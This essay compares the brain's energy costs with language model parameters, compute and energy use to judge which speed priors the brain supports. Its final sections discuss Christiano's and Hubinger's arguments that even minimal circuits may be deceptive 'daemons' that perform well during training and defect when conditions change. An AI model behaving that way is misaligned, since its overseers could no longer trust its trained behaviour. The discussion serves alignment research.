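Equal percentage changes in neuron number, standing activity and hard thought have very different effects on the brain's energy use because the three contribute such different amounts to it. The table is based on 350 kilocalories a day for the whole brain, with about half assumed to go to standing activity, and a 5% increase during hard thought.

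| Change | Additional kilocalories per day | Increase in the brain's energy use |
|---|---|---|
| 5% more neurons | 17.5 | 5% |
| 5% higher standing firing rate | About 9 | About 2.5% |
| Two hours of hard thought instead of none | 1.5 | 0.4% |
| Twice as many neurons | 350 | 100% |
| Twice the standing firing rate | About 175 | About 50% |
| Four hours of hard thought instead of two | 1.5 | 0.4% |

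Most estimates attribute 60% to 70% of the cortex's energy use to signalling. If signalling energy rose in proportion to firing rate, doubling the rate would increase the cortex's energy use by 60% to 70%. The actual increase would be somewhat smaller, because each additional spike uses less energy at higher rates.

Herculano-Houzel calculates a higher figure for the human brain from its glucose use, 516 kilocalories a day. Her oxygen figures give roughly 380, close to the 350 used here. A higher total would raise every row in proportion, so the comparison between rows would stay the same.

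The difference in energy use between a larger brain and longer thinking remains large despite uncertainty about how much energy effortful thought uses. If hard thought raises the brain's energy use by 5%, a brain 1% larger uses as much additional energy as nearly five more hours of hard thought every day. The equivalent is about two and a half hours if thought adds 10%, and 24 hours if it adds only 1%.

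Thinking time also has a ceiling that brain size does not. An animal that concentrated 24 hours a day would use only 5% more brain energy than one that never concentrated, the same increase as from having 5% more neurons. The guppy lines diverged by more than 10% in neuron number within five generations. Differences in brain size therefore give selection on energy much more to act on than differences in thinking time do.

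Selection could still, in principle, act against the energy used in thinking. Two hours of hard thought add about 0.09% to the body's resting energy use. If each additional 1% of energy use reduced an animal's number of offspring by 1%, those two hours would reduce it by 0.09%. In a breeding population of 10,000, a disadvantage starts to outweigh chance at around 0.005%. But 2 more kilocalories of food would replace the energy used, so selection would act against the thinking only if it were almost useless.

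Premise 2 is therefore partly right. Selection on energy use penalizes the number of neurons, as the premise requires, and hardly penalizes the time spent on a problem. But it also penalizes activity per second, which the premise leaves out. The male mice reduced that activity without losing any neurons, and there was no sign that they spent less time on each scene.

When a smaller brain can do the same work by taking longer, a penalty on energy favours the smaller brain. Suppose one animal has half as many neurons as another and needs four hours to solve problems that the other solves in two. Its brain uses about 175 fewer kilocalories a day, and even at the full-sized brain's rate, the two additional hours of thought add only 1.5 kilocalories. Some problems may be beyond the smaller brain however long it takes, and others have to be solved before a predator arrives. These limits, rather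 than the energy used by longer thought, would stop selection from favouring the smaller brain.

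## Which quantities in a neural network correspond to brain costs

Premise 3 matches brain tissue to a model's parameters and thinking time to its runtime. But selection on energy also penalizes the tissue's activity, which seems more like a model's computation than its parameters. How much a model's size and computation can vary independently depends on its design.

### Two operations per parameter

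During a forward pass, a network multiplies each incoming number by a parameter and adds the result to a running total. That makes two floating-point operations per parameter. Engineers call a network *dense* if it uses every parameter on every token. For a dense network,

FLOPs per token ≈ 2 × number of parameters

Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, estimates the cost of running a language model using the rule that a dense model performs about two operations per parameter for each token. A dense model with 100 billion parameters therefore performs about 200 billion operations per token. Doubling the model's size doubles its compute per token, so penalizing either quantity also penalizes the other.

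Energy use follows a similar pattern. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) measured models of different sizes on a single GPU and found that energy use grew roughly as the number of parameters^0.91, so doubling the parameters multiplied energy use by about 1.9. By Karbowski's rule, doubling a brain's volume multiplies its energy use by about 1.8. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the larger models used more energy partly because they took longer to finish.

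The two-FLOPs rule leaves out operations that don't use parameters. Most language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to compare each token with earlier ones, and the rule doesn't count these comparisons. According to the formula in *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026), they add 4 × s × d operations per token in each layer, where s is the number of tokens in the text so far and d is the width of the layer. A model with 80 standard layers of width 10,000 has about 96 billion parameters, so the rule gives 192 billion operations per token. The comparisons add 32 billion, or 17%, at 10,000 tokens, and another 192 billion, or 100%, at 60,000 tokens.

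Newer designs have made this addition much smaller. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report from the company DeepSeek, describes a model whose operations per generated token rise by only a quarter as the text grows from 4,000 tokens to a million. In such a model, compute per step depends almost entirely on the number of parameters used in that step, which is a small fraction of the number stored.

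### Storing many parameters and using few

A *mixture-of-experts* model replaces part of each layer with many smaller networks, called experts. For each token, a router scores the experts and only the few with the highest scores run. The rule then applies to the *active* parameters, the ones the model uses for that token:

FLOPs per token ≈ 2 × number of active parameters

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes one model with 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and another with 284 billion, 13 billion of them active. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls this design, which uses only some of a model's parameters at each step, the de facto standard for frontier models. Size and compute per step are therefore separate quantities in most of the strongest models.

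An additional expert takes a little computation even when it never runs, because the router has to score it. In the formula from *LLaDA MoE v2*, scoring an expert takes 2d operations, while running it takes 6d times the expert's width. An expert with a width of 2,000 therefore takes 6,000 times as many operations to run as to score.

Cheng and colleagues describe Engram, a lookup table inside the model. A fixed formula turns the last few tokens into row numbers, and the model fetches those rows. Adding rows adds parameters but no operations. They attached tables with up to 13 billion parameters to a 3-billion-parameter model, and its predictions kept improving as the table grew. They call the inactive parameters a "free" budget.

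But stored parameters could not entirely replace computation. When Cheng and colleagues held both total and active parameters fixed, the best models had 20% to 25% of their inactive parameters in the table and the rest in experts. Moving many more into the table made predictions worse because it left the model with too few experts.

Designers can also reduce the number of distinct parameters without reducing the computation. *Tying the Loop* (2026) proposes doing this by letting several layers share the same experts. Each shared parameter is then used in more than two operations per token.

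### Using the same parameters for longer

Step-by-step reasoning adds steps without changing a model's size or its compute per step, because each additional token takes another pass through the same parameters.

Suppose that a dense model has 100 billion parameters, while a mixture-of-experts model stores a trillion and uses 50 billion per token. Each answers a question in either 100 or 10,000 tokens. Leaving out attention and the reading of the question, the two-FLOPs rule gives these totals:

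| Model | Stored parameters | Operations per token | Tokens | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 100 billion | 200 billion | 100 | 20 trillion |
| Dense | 100 billion | 200 billion | 10,000 | 2,000 trillion |
| Mixture-of-experts | 1 trillion | 100 billion | 100 | 10 trillion |
| Mixture-of-experts | 1 trillion | 100 billion | 10,000 | 1,000 trillion |

The second model is close to a real one, Mistral Large 4, which has 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. The French company Mistral released it as a preview in October 2026.

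A penalty on size strongly favours the dense model, which is ten times smaller. A penalty on compute per step favours the mixture-of-experts model, which uses half as much compute per token. A penalty on runtime also favours the mixture-of-experts model if both models' answers are equally long, but a hundredfold difference in length would outweigh the twofold difference in compute per step.

### Counterparts and their limits

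The table sets out the most plausible counterparts. Each pair plays a similar role in computation, but the energy involved can behave quite differently.

| In a brain | In a model | What they share | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | Parameters | They store what the system has learned | A synapse computes where it is, while a chip has to fetch its parameters |
| Standing activity | Compute per second | It measures how hard the machinery is working | A brain keeps signalling between tasks, while a model without requests stops |
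| Sparse firing | Active parameters | Only part of the machinery works at any moment | A silent neuron still uses a lot of energy, while an unused expert uses little |
| Time on a problem | Number of tokens | Harder problems take more of it | Extra time adds little to a brain's energy use, while every extra token takes a full pass |

Synapses and parameters match well as stores of information. In the essay *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell points out that a synapse combines memory, computation and learning. Most computers keep memory and arithmetic apart, so they have to move parameters to where the arithmetic happens. A brain leaves its synapses in place and sends spikes between neurons. Cannell estimates that this moves about 10,000 times fewer values, because a neuron has one output but thousands of connections.

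This arrangement also stops a brain from reusing a synapse elsewhere the way *Tying the Loop* reuses an expert. If two parts of the brain need the same connection, each must grow its own. In this respect, brain tissue resembles a dense network, where more computation per step requires more stored connections.

Resting nerve terminals seem to account for only about 2% of the energy a neuron uses for upkeep, so upkeep energy goes more to neurons and their wiring than to synapses. Adding a synapse to an existing neuron therefore increases the brain's energy use mainly through signalling, while adding a neuron increases both upkeep and signalling. This makes an extra neuron the better example of energy use due to size.

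In the worked example for rat cortex, a neuron that never fired would still use about 40% as much energy as an average neuron. By contrast, when the router in a mixture-of-experts network passes over an expert, that expert requires no arithmetic apart from the scoring, and the chip doesn't have to fetch its parameters.

The expert still takes up memory, however. *Tying the Loop* notes that all of a model's parameters have to be in memory even though each token uses only a few. A larger model may therefore need more chips, and every chip draws some power even when idle. This *static power* is the closest thing in a computer to upkeep. Engram avoids much of it by keeping its table in the host computer's ordinary memory instead of on the GPUs. Cheng and colleagues found that this slowed the model by less than 3% with a table of 100 billion parameters. A brain has no such low-power storage for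 connections it rarely needs. The cerebellum's tiny granule cells are perhaps the closest equivalent, but they still use energy continuously.

On a busy server, an unused expert also rarely stays unused. Servers process many users' tokens together in a *batch*, and different tokens need different experts. *XShare* (2026) reports that batches of 32 and 64 tokens together activated 62% and 95% of all the experts. Chance alone produces numbers like these. If each token picks a fraction f of the experts at random, a batch of b tokens picks

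share of experts used = 1 − (1 − f)^b

When f is 1/32, a batch of 32 tokens uses 64% of the experts. Similarly, over a longer period, a quiet neuron fires for some inputs and not for others.

Sparse firing and active parameters match more closely. Both determine how much work the system does per step without changing what it stores, and Cheng and colleagues cite sparse firing in brains as a precedent for sparse models. The saving is larger in a model, where halving the active parameters halves the operations per token. Halving the firing rate in the rat cortex example saves only 30% of the energy, because upkeep still uses energy.

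Compute per second is a less exact counterpart to standing activity. A model with no requests performs no operations, like a brain whose neurons are all silent, but no healthy brain enters that state. A server that always has work is a better comparison. A brain can't run its neurons much faster, so its compute per second is a fairly stable multiple of its compute per step. The same model, however, can run at different speeds on different hardware, which changes its compute per second. If the speed is fixed, compute per step is the property of the model that corresponds to standing activity.

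Time and tokens match closely as measures of work, as the experiment by de Varda, Fedorenko and their colleagues showed, but not as measures of energy. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured 46 generative models on recent GPUs. When language models solved science problems with reasoning switched on, they averaged 6,988 tokens and 4,625 joules per answer. In ordinary conversation without reasoning, they averaged 717 tokens and 184 joules.

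Ten times as many tokens took 25 times as much energy because longer answers need more memory. While a model writes, the server stores intermediate results for every earlier token, known as the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. As the cache fills the memory, the server can handle fewer users at once, which raises the energy used per token. Qwen 3 32B could serve 512 conversations at a time but only 128 reasoning problems, and its energy use per token rose from 0.151 joules for conversations to 0.312 joules for reasoning problems.

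By contrast, if concentration adds 5% to a brain's 17 watts, 4,625 joules would supply the extra energy for an hour and a half of hard thought.

### Where a model's energy goes

In August 2025, Google published a detailed breakdown of the Gemini assistant's energy use, *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recorded the electricity used by the machines that run Gemini and divided it by the number of prompts. The median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours, as much as a human brain uses in about 50 seconds.

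| Item | Watt-hours per prompt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips while working | 0.14 | 58% |
| Ordinary processors and memory in the same machines | 0.06 | 25% |
| Idle machines held in reserve | 0.02 | 10% |
| Cooling, power conversion and other overhead | 0.02 | 8% |

(The shares come from unrounded figures.)

Counting only the AI chips, in the most efficient data centres, would have given an estimate of 0.10 watt-hours. Published estimates differ largely because they count different things. *TokenPowerBench* (2025) finds that GPUs typically account for over 60% of the energy a server uses, and fans for a few percent.

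Google's largest item combines arithmetic, the movement of data and static power. Karfakis, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TokenJoule*, separate them for the A100, an older GPU for which researchers have measured the energy of individual operations:

energy = Σ (amount of each activity × energy per unit) + static power × time

The sum covers arithmetic, each level of memory and the links between chips. The equation resembles the one for the cortex. In tests on a single GPU, its predictions of the energy used to run models differed from measurements by 3.4% on average.

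On this chip, one operation in a matrix multiplication takes 0.70 picojoules, and reading one byte from main memory takes 104.88. A parameter usually occupies two bytes, so fetching it takes 210 picojoules. Using it for one token takes two operations, or 1.4 picojoules. Fetching a parameter therefore takes about 150 times as much energy as using it for one token.

Jobs that take the same time can also use very different amounts of energy. Karfakis and colleagues found runs on the A100 that were within 10% of each other in duration but differed by up to 6.6 times in energy use per GPU. For example, while parameters load from memory, a chip may do arithmetic that has no effect on the result. The hardware multiplies numbers in blocks of fixed size, so it pads small batches with zeros. In one set of tests, this padding raised the number of operations as much as 64-fold without slowing the model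 down, because memory was the bottleneck. Seconds, operations and joules are different measures of runtime, and penalizing one may not have the same effect as penalizing another.

### Sharing the weights

Batching spreads the energy for fetching parameters over many users. The chip reads a parameter once, applies it to every token in the batch, and then reads the next. For a dense model with N parameters serving b users at a time, the figures for the A100 give

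energy per token ≈ N × (210 ÷ b + 1.4) picojoules

The two terms are equal at a batch of 150. Erdil finds the best batch size for time similarly, by setting the time for reading parameters equal to the time for arithmetic. An A100 can perform about 312 trillion operations and read about 2 trillion bytes a second, which again gives a batch of roughly 150. Smaller batches waste most of the chip's arithmetic capacity, while larger ones make each user wait longer without further reducing the cost per token.

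The same calculation for the two models in the example shows how the energy needed to store parameters changes. It assumes that all the mixture-of-experts model's parameters are in experts, and that each token uses a random 5% of them.

| Tokens in the batch | Dense, joules per token | Mixture-of-experts, joules per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.1 | 10.6 |
| 64 | 0.47 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
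| 5,000 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

For a single user, the mixture-of-experts model needs half as much energy as the dense model, as its operation count would suggest. In a batch of 64, it needs seven times as much, because the tokens together use nearly all of its trillion parameters. It uses less energy again only above about 2,700 tokens, where so many users share each fetch that arithmetic accounts for most of the energy. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025) reports that, with moderate batches, the time a layer takes also depends mainly on how many different experts the chip has to fetch.

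These numbers are too low for real servers because they leave out static power, the KV cache and the links between chips. For Qwen 3 32B in a batch of 512, the formula gives 0.06 joules per token, while Chung and colleagues measured 0.15 on a newer chip. Including static power would also add more to the mixture-of-experts model's energy use than to the dense model's, because at two bytes per parameter it fills at least 25 A100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each, while the dense model fits on three.

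Measured energy use depends heavily on the number of active parameters, but stored parameters also matter. Chung and colleagues found that a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, used 3.56 times less energy per token than a dense model with 32 billion. But a model with 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active, used more energy per token than the dense model despite doing less arithmetic, because it needed more GPUs.

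Larger batches reduced energy per token by a factor of three to five in their tests. The gain can depend on spare memory. On a single H100, a newer GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, a 120-billion-parameter model could serve only 64 requests at once. Two H100s could serve 2,048 and, at their most efficient, used 68% less energy per token because more requests could share the hardware.

If a brain fetched its connections from a separate memory, as a GPU does, it could not spread the energy this takes over many users, because it has only one. Cannell estimates that a GPU system would need about 300 kilowatts just to read the weights of a brain-sized network 100 times a second. He also calculates that a GPU from 2021 could do the arithmetic for such a network at the brain's pace, but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed to hold it. An operator would therefore need about 1,000 chips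 to store one copy of the weights, and those chips could do the arithmetic for 1,000 instances of the network at once. A data centre can serve 1,000 users this way, but an animal needs only one instance and would leave most of that capacity unused.

Data centres can also give idle chips other work. Elsworth and colleagues report that Google moves models between machines as demand changes, and that better use of machines reduced the energy per prompt by a factor of 1.4 in a year. Google still keeps some machines idle, partly to respond quickly when demand jumps. Jamadar and colleagues similarly suggest that background activity keeps the brain ready to respond. But Google's idle machines use about a tenth of the energy, whereas the brain uses nearly all of its energy whether or not a demanding task arrives.

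Batching and reassignment reduce each user's share of the energy that a model's size requires, but each token still needs its own arithmetic. With enough users, the energy per answer becomes closer to proportional to the number of operations, which depends on both compute per step and the number of steps. By contrast, a single animal supplies the energy for all of its brain's tissue and activity.

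### Applying the brain's prices to a model

The dense and mixture-of-experts models can show what the brain's way of charging would do to an artificial network. Suppose that both models run continuously at the same number of passes per second, and that energy use per second has the same form as in the cortex:

energy per second = upkeep × stored parameters + price per operation × operations per second

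Let the dense model use 1 unit, divided as in the example of rat cortex into 0.4 for upkeep and 0.6 for activity. The mixture-of-experts model stores ten times as many parameters and performs half as many operations, so it uses

(0.4 × 10) + (0.6 × 0.5) = 4.3 units

If upkeep takes 30% of the dense model's energy, as in the recent figures for grey matter, the result is about 3.4 units. If it takes 60%, the high estimate for the cortex, the result is 6.2. A model that stores a trillion parameters and uses a twentieth of them at a time is economical in a data centre with enough users, but it would use a great deal of energy as brain tissue. This supports the part of premise 3 that matches tissue to parameters.

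Activity still affects energy use under these energy figures. If the dense model could reach the same performance with half as many operations per second and the same number of parameters, it would use 30% less energy. A network that used only some of its parameters at a time could do this. The claim that the brain's energy use penalizes "parameters, not FLOPs per pass" is therefore half right, because it penalizes both, and in a dense network reducing one also reduces the other.

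The length of the answer would have little effect on total energy use. The dense model would perform 100 times as many operations to write 10,000 tokens as to write 100. But if it used energy the way a brain does, it would have spent nearly all of that energy on other activity anyway. Working on the problem would add at most about 5% to its usual power, or 0.05 units per second.

In Premise 3, tissue should therefore correspond to stored parameters, tissue activity to compute per step at a given pace, and thinking time to the number of steps. Runtime is compute per step times the number of steps. The brain's energy use penalizes compute per step but adds almost no penalty for more steps.

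## Which kind of speed prior the brain supports

Researchers use "speed prior" for several measures that treat compute per step and the number of steps differently, so the brain may be a good example of only some of them.

### Program length plus running time

The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a measure that combines the length of a program with the time it takes to run. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, define it for a string of symbols x as

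Kt(x) = the lowest value of [length in bits + log₂(number of steps)] among all programs that print x

Because of the logarithm, doubling the running time raises the cost by as much as adding one bit to the program. To turn this cost into a prior, Filan and colleagues give each program the weight

2^(−length) ÷ number of steps

and add up the weights of all the programs that print x. The name "speed prior" comes from an earlier proposal that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 2002. Filan and colleagues show that, up to a constant factor, his prior gives each program the weight

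2^(−2 × length) ÷ number of steps

*The New AI* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes Schmidhuber's prior as a procedure based on coin tosses. A computer starts with an empty program and a small allowance of steps. Whenever it uses up the allowance, it tosses a coin to decide whether to double the allowance or stop. Whenever it needs another bit of program, it tosses a coin to choose the bit and halves the allowance. Each doubling of the running time halves the probability of getting that far. Each additional bit of program divides that probability by four, because one toss has to produce the right bit and another has to restore the allowance to its previous size.

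Schmidhuber's prior thus penalizes length more heavily, relative to time, than the version by Filan and colleagues. Suppose one program is 100 bits long and takes 2²⁰ steps (about a million), and another is 108 bits long and takes 2¹⁰ steps (about a thousand). Filan and colleagues' version gives the faster program 4 times as much weight as the shorter one, while Schmidhuber's gives the shorter program 64 times as much weight as the faster one.

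Schmidhuber proposed his prior for predicting sequences of data, and his proposal did not concern deception. He assumed that whatever generates the data has limited computing resources, so outputs that take a long time to compute should be unlikely. He meant his prior to replace Ray Solomonoff's, which depends only on program length and which no computer can calculate exactly. Computers can calculate both speed priors, but Filan and colleagues proved that the time this takes grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the data. Neither speed prior can therefore be applied exactly in training a large model.

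A Turing machine does a fixed amount of work in each step, so its number of steps measures total work and elapsed time. In a brain, billions of neurons work at once, so a second of thought involves an enormous amount of work but only a few hundred steps in series. Comparing a brain with a speed prior therefore requires a measure that separates total work from elapsed time.

### Size and depth in a circuit

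Two circuits can have the same size but different depths. For example, a circuit can add 1,024 numbers to a running total one at a time, or it can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on until one sum remains. Both designs need 1,023 additions, so they have the same size, but the running total has a depth of 1,023 and the pairwise design has a depth of 10.

These circuits contain no loops, so every gate operates exactly once for each input. The number of operations therefore equals the number of gates, and it is the same for easy and hard inputs. A program, however, can reuse its instructions. If it repeats a loop of 50 instructions 1,000 times, it stores 50 instructions but carries out 50,000 steps. A loop-free circuit that does the same work with one gate per step needs 50,000 gates. A penalty on the size of such a circuit is therefore also a penalty on its runtime.

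A dense network resembles a loop-free circuit only during a single forward pass, since each additional token reuses the same parameters.

Penalizing circuit size also favors simplicity, because a small circuit always has a fairly short description. Listing each gate's type and the sources of its two inputs fully describes a circuit. For a circuit of 1,000 gates with few inputs, this takes roughly 24 bits per gate, or about 24,000 bits in total: 4 bits to choose among the 16 possible two-input operations and about 10 for each source. However, a short description doesn't guarantee a small circuit, as the program with the loop shows.

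Hubinger points out a practical advantage of basing the prior on circuit size. Infinitely many Turing machines can finish in the same number of steps, since a machine can contain any number of instructions it never uses. A prior over Turing machines therefore has to penalize length as well as time, and someone has to choose how much weight each gets. Only finitely many circuits have a given size and number of inputs, so a prior over circuits can penalize size alone. But Hubinger knows of no particular reason why the balance circuit size strikes between length and time would be the right one for preventing deception.

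### Hubinger's argument from the brain

Hubinger's 2022 comparison between speed priors and brains is based on the fact that a brain, compared with a computer, has a huge amount of memory close at hand but carries out serial steps very slowly. If this design acts as a prior on what the brain can learn, that prior strongly favours speed, because it penalizes long serial computations more than storage. He added that energy efficiency is closely related to speed, so a speed prior should be good at modelling anything that selection has made energy-efficient.

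This argument covers two searches. A person's brain searches for useful skills and beliefs during a lifetime, and evolution searched for useful brains. In the first search, storing one more memory takes little extra energy because the tissue already exists, except perhaps in flies. Storage takes much more energy in the second search, because an animal that needs more storage than its synapses can provide has to grow more tissue, which uses energy for the rest of the animal's life. An animal whose brain replaced calculation with a vast table of memorised answers would need more food every day.

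Serial computation takes a lot of time but little extra energy. An animal can easily replace the energy it uses in an extra hour of concentration, but it cannot use that hour for anything else.

Energy efficiency and speed are related only in some cases. If a brain finds a way to do the same job with fewer spikes per second, it saves energy and does less computation. But finishing sooner can use more energy. Suppose part of a brain has to add 1,024 numbers, and each adder uses the same power whether busy or idle. With 512 adders, it can finish in 10 steps by adding in pairs. With a single adder, it takes 1,023 steps but uses less than 1% as much energy per second. In this case, a penalty on energy favours the single adder, and only a deadline favours using 512.

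Real neurons save some energy when they fire less, so the difference would be smaller. Selection for energy efficiency can still favour serial over parallel computation, whereas a penalty on depth would do the opposite.

### The hundred-step limit

Deadlines restrict the brain's quick responses severely. Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard, two computer scientists at the University of Rochester, drew attention to this in 1982. Feldman, Fanty and colleagues (1987), in *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks*, give the numbers. People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs. At 5 milliseconds a step, the brain has time for

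500 ÷ 5 = 100 steps in series

The best AI programs of the 1980s did these tasks less well and took millions of steps, so the brain must do a great deal in parallel during each step. Feldman (1986), in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, concludes that the brain cannot work like an ordinary computer, whose processor fetches stored data and handles it piece by piece, because this would be far too slow. The brain has to keep its knowledge in the connections that do the computing, much as Hubinger describes.

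This limit comes from the need to react quickly, not from energy use. If recognising a picture took 1,000 steps instead of 100, it would take 5 seconds instead of half a second. At the usual estimate of 5% extra energy use during a task, the brain would use about 4 extra joules, or a thousandth of a kilocalorie, over the additional 4.5 seconds. But an animal that took 5 seconds to recognise a predator would often die.

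Energy use may still be one reason neurons are slow. A membrane's response time depends on its electrical resistance multiplied by its capacitance. A leakier membrane has less resistance and responds faster, but its pumps use more energy to offset the leak. Halving the resistance would roughly double the 342 million ATP molecules a second that a neuron in the rat cortex uses for this. Selection for low energy use may thus have made each step longer, leaving time for fewer steps before a deadline.

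Feldman applies the hundred-step limit only to simple behaviours. Someone who thinks about a problem for an hour has time for about 720,000 steps, and can take more by continuing the next day. The limit resembles a penalty on depth for tasks with a deadline, not a general penalty on the number of steps.

A brain also cannot always make up for limited depth by working on more things at once. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues explain that a shallow network can represent almost anything if it has enough units, but the number it needs typically grows exponentially. Feldman gives an example where even much slower growth would require too many neurons. Each eye sends about a million fibres to the brain. A visual system with a separate neuron for every possible line between two points would need about a million times a million neurons, or 10¹², roughly ten times as many as the whole brain has.

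Without a limit on width, a penalty on depth would favour memorisation. A circuit can look up one of a million stored answers using only a few dozen levels of gates, because each level can halve the number of remaining candidates. If calculating the answer takes hundreds of levels, a pure depth penalty favours the lookup table. A brain would need a lot of energy to run the neurons for such a table, so its energy limit counters the bias towards memorisation that a depth limit alone would create.

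### Matching the costs to the priors

The biological evidence matches some speed priors much better than others.

| What a prior could penalize | Pressure on the brain | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit size over one short interval | Energy for neurons and their activity | Good |
| Circuit depth in a quick response | Slow neurons and deadlines | Good |
| Number of steps in long deliberation | Energy for extra thinking time | Poor |
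| Program length | Neither energy nor slow neurons directly | Unclear |

The match with circuit size depends on the length of the interval. Over a few milliseconds, one can treat a brain as a loop-free circuit in which each neuron is used once. Over an hour, signals pass through the same neurons repeatedly, so a loop-free circuit for the whole hour would need a separate copy of each neuron for each of the 720,000 steps. Penalizing the size of that circuit would penalize longer deliberation, which the brain's energy use does very little. Deliberation may carry other penalties, such as missed opportunities, but the energy figures are not evidence for them.

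Even over a short interval, circuit size matches a brain's energy use imperfectly. It counts every gate equally, while a neuron's energy use depends on how often it fires. It also leaves out the connections between gates. One reader suggested to Hubinger a prior that favors solutions that finish sooner on a three-dimensional circuit, where longer wires take up more space and carry signals more slowly. Hubinger thought this was basically a circuit-size prior and asked how it differed. Wiring does matter in a brain, because long axons use energy, fill the white matter and delay signals. Two brains with the same number of neurons can therefore differ in both energy use and speed.

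### Does evolution ignore serial depth?

A penalty on energy would still allow evolution to produce long serial computations, as long as they used little tissue. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn made a similar point in comments on a 2023 essay by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* preserves the exchange. Oliver Habryka and another participant had defended comparisons between evolution and deep learning. 1a3orn replied that deep learning strongly favours shallow circuits with few steps in series, while evolution would retain a mutation that led to 10⁷ serial operations if they used little energy.

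At 5 milliseconds each, 10⁷ steps would take a brain about 14 hours. On the usual estimate, that much hard thought would use around 10 kilocalories of extra energy, which an animal could spare for a useful result. In this respect the metabolic evidence supports 1a3orn. It is the wrong evidence for quick responses, because an animal that needed 10⁷ steps to recognise a predator would not survive to reproduce, however little energy it used.

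When another participant asked about the figure, 1a3orn gave a broader explanation. A mutation changes the instructions for building a protein, which affects how the protein folds, how the brain develops, and how the animal behaves and competes with others. Evolution does not have to calculate any of this long chain of events, because the physical world carries it out. Simplicity for evolution therefore probably depends on the length of the genetic instructions. Deep learning has to find a solution that runs within a short circuit, so people who transfer intuitions from one to the other may expect the wrong kinds of solutions. 1a3orn thinks this explains why researchers spend so much effort looking for models that contain their own internal search, which 1a3orn considers a mistake.

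The other participant accepted that serial depth makes deep learning somewhat more like a brain than like evolution, but thought both comparisons remained useful. This participant still worried about models that search while they run, and expected such search to involve software built around a model more than the model's parameters. A third participant asked what would follow if a network's biases depended more on how its parameters determine its behaviour than on the training algorithm. If so, 1a3orn's case would be stronger, because the limit on depth comes from the network's design.

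The claim about shallow circuits applies best to a single forward pass. Reasoning models can take many more serial steps by writing out a chain of thought. Because people can read this text, researchers now try to measure separately how much serial computation a model can do without writing it down. Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes such a measure, based on a 2026 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind. Evolution may select against slow reactions more strongly than against long deliberation. Similarly, each of a reasoning model's passes is limited, but its answers can be much longer.

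### Can the smallest circuit be deceptive?

Of the two penalties that match the brain, the one on circuit size has received more attention as a way to prevent deception. In 2018, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked in *Open question* whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be a "daemon", a system with its own goals that solves the problem only because doing so currently serves them. Such a system might predict well because it has realised that training keeps only good predictors, then stop predicting well once conditions change.

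Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit could not be a daemon. If a circuit computes whether it should predict well, and the answer is always yes, one could remove that reasoning and build in the answer. The new circuit would be smaller and could never decide to predict badly. A daemon also has to solve the problem, so it should contain a smaller circuit that does only that.

The second argument is hard to turn into a proof because the useful work and the scheming may share the same gates. In the worst case, the daemon could be cryptographically scrambled, so no efficient procedure could take it apart and produce the smaller circuit. A smaller circuit might still exist, but a proof would have to show that it exists without giving a practical way to find it. Christiano also noted that researchers lack precise definitions of "daemon" and "ordinary problem".

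He did not expect the answer to matter much in itself, because almost every realistic learning method also has a strong preference for simplicity. He was fairly convinced that daemons are a problem for Solomonoff's prior, which ignores running time. Under that prior, a short program can contain a powerful reasoner with a simple goal and unlimited computation.

Hubinger argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) that even the smallest circuit can be deceptive if it solves problems by learning. He accepted that deception takes extra computation, but a penalty on the circuit that does the learning may not carry over to whatever that circuit learns.

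1. Take a set of tasks for which the smallest circuit with a given average score first searches for a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and then follows it. For example, each task might supply some labelled images and ask for the label of a new one.
2. Suppose that the search finds a deceptive policy for at least one of these tasks.
3. Combine the whole set into one large task, which begins by selecting one of the original tasks at random.
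4. A circuit's expected score on the large task equals its average score on the set. The smallest circuit that reaches the required score is therefore the same as before.
5. This circuit follows the deceptive policy whenever the large task selects the problematic one. The smallest circuit for a single task can therefore be deceptive.

The argument relies on the difference between a fast search and a search for fast policies. A search that has to fit into a small circuit lacks the resources to look for the most efficient policy, so it will tend to settle for one that is easy to find, and often simple. If simple policies for difficult tasks tend to be deceptive, the preference for simplicity returns, along with the risk of deception, even though the circuit was selected for its small size. Hubinger calls preventing this "forwarding the guarantee" and considers it an open problem.

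### Objections to the argument

The proof shows only that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks can be deceptive, so can the smallest circuit for a single task. One commenter pointed out that it doesn't use any property of deception or the fact that the circuit searches, so it would work equally well for any other property a circuit might have. Hubinger agreed that the proof is more general, and replied that the story about search gives a reason to believe its assumptions. The case for worry therefore depends on steps 1 and 2, which he made plausible but did not prove.

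Another commenter questioned step 1. People use machine learning because they don't know how to write a good image classifier by hand, but that doesn't mean learning is the most efficient way to classify images. If the smallest circuit leaves out unnecessary reasoning about deception, it should also leave out an unnecessary search and contain the finished policy instead. If there are several tasks, the circuit could identify the current one and run the policy for it.

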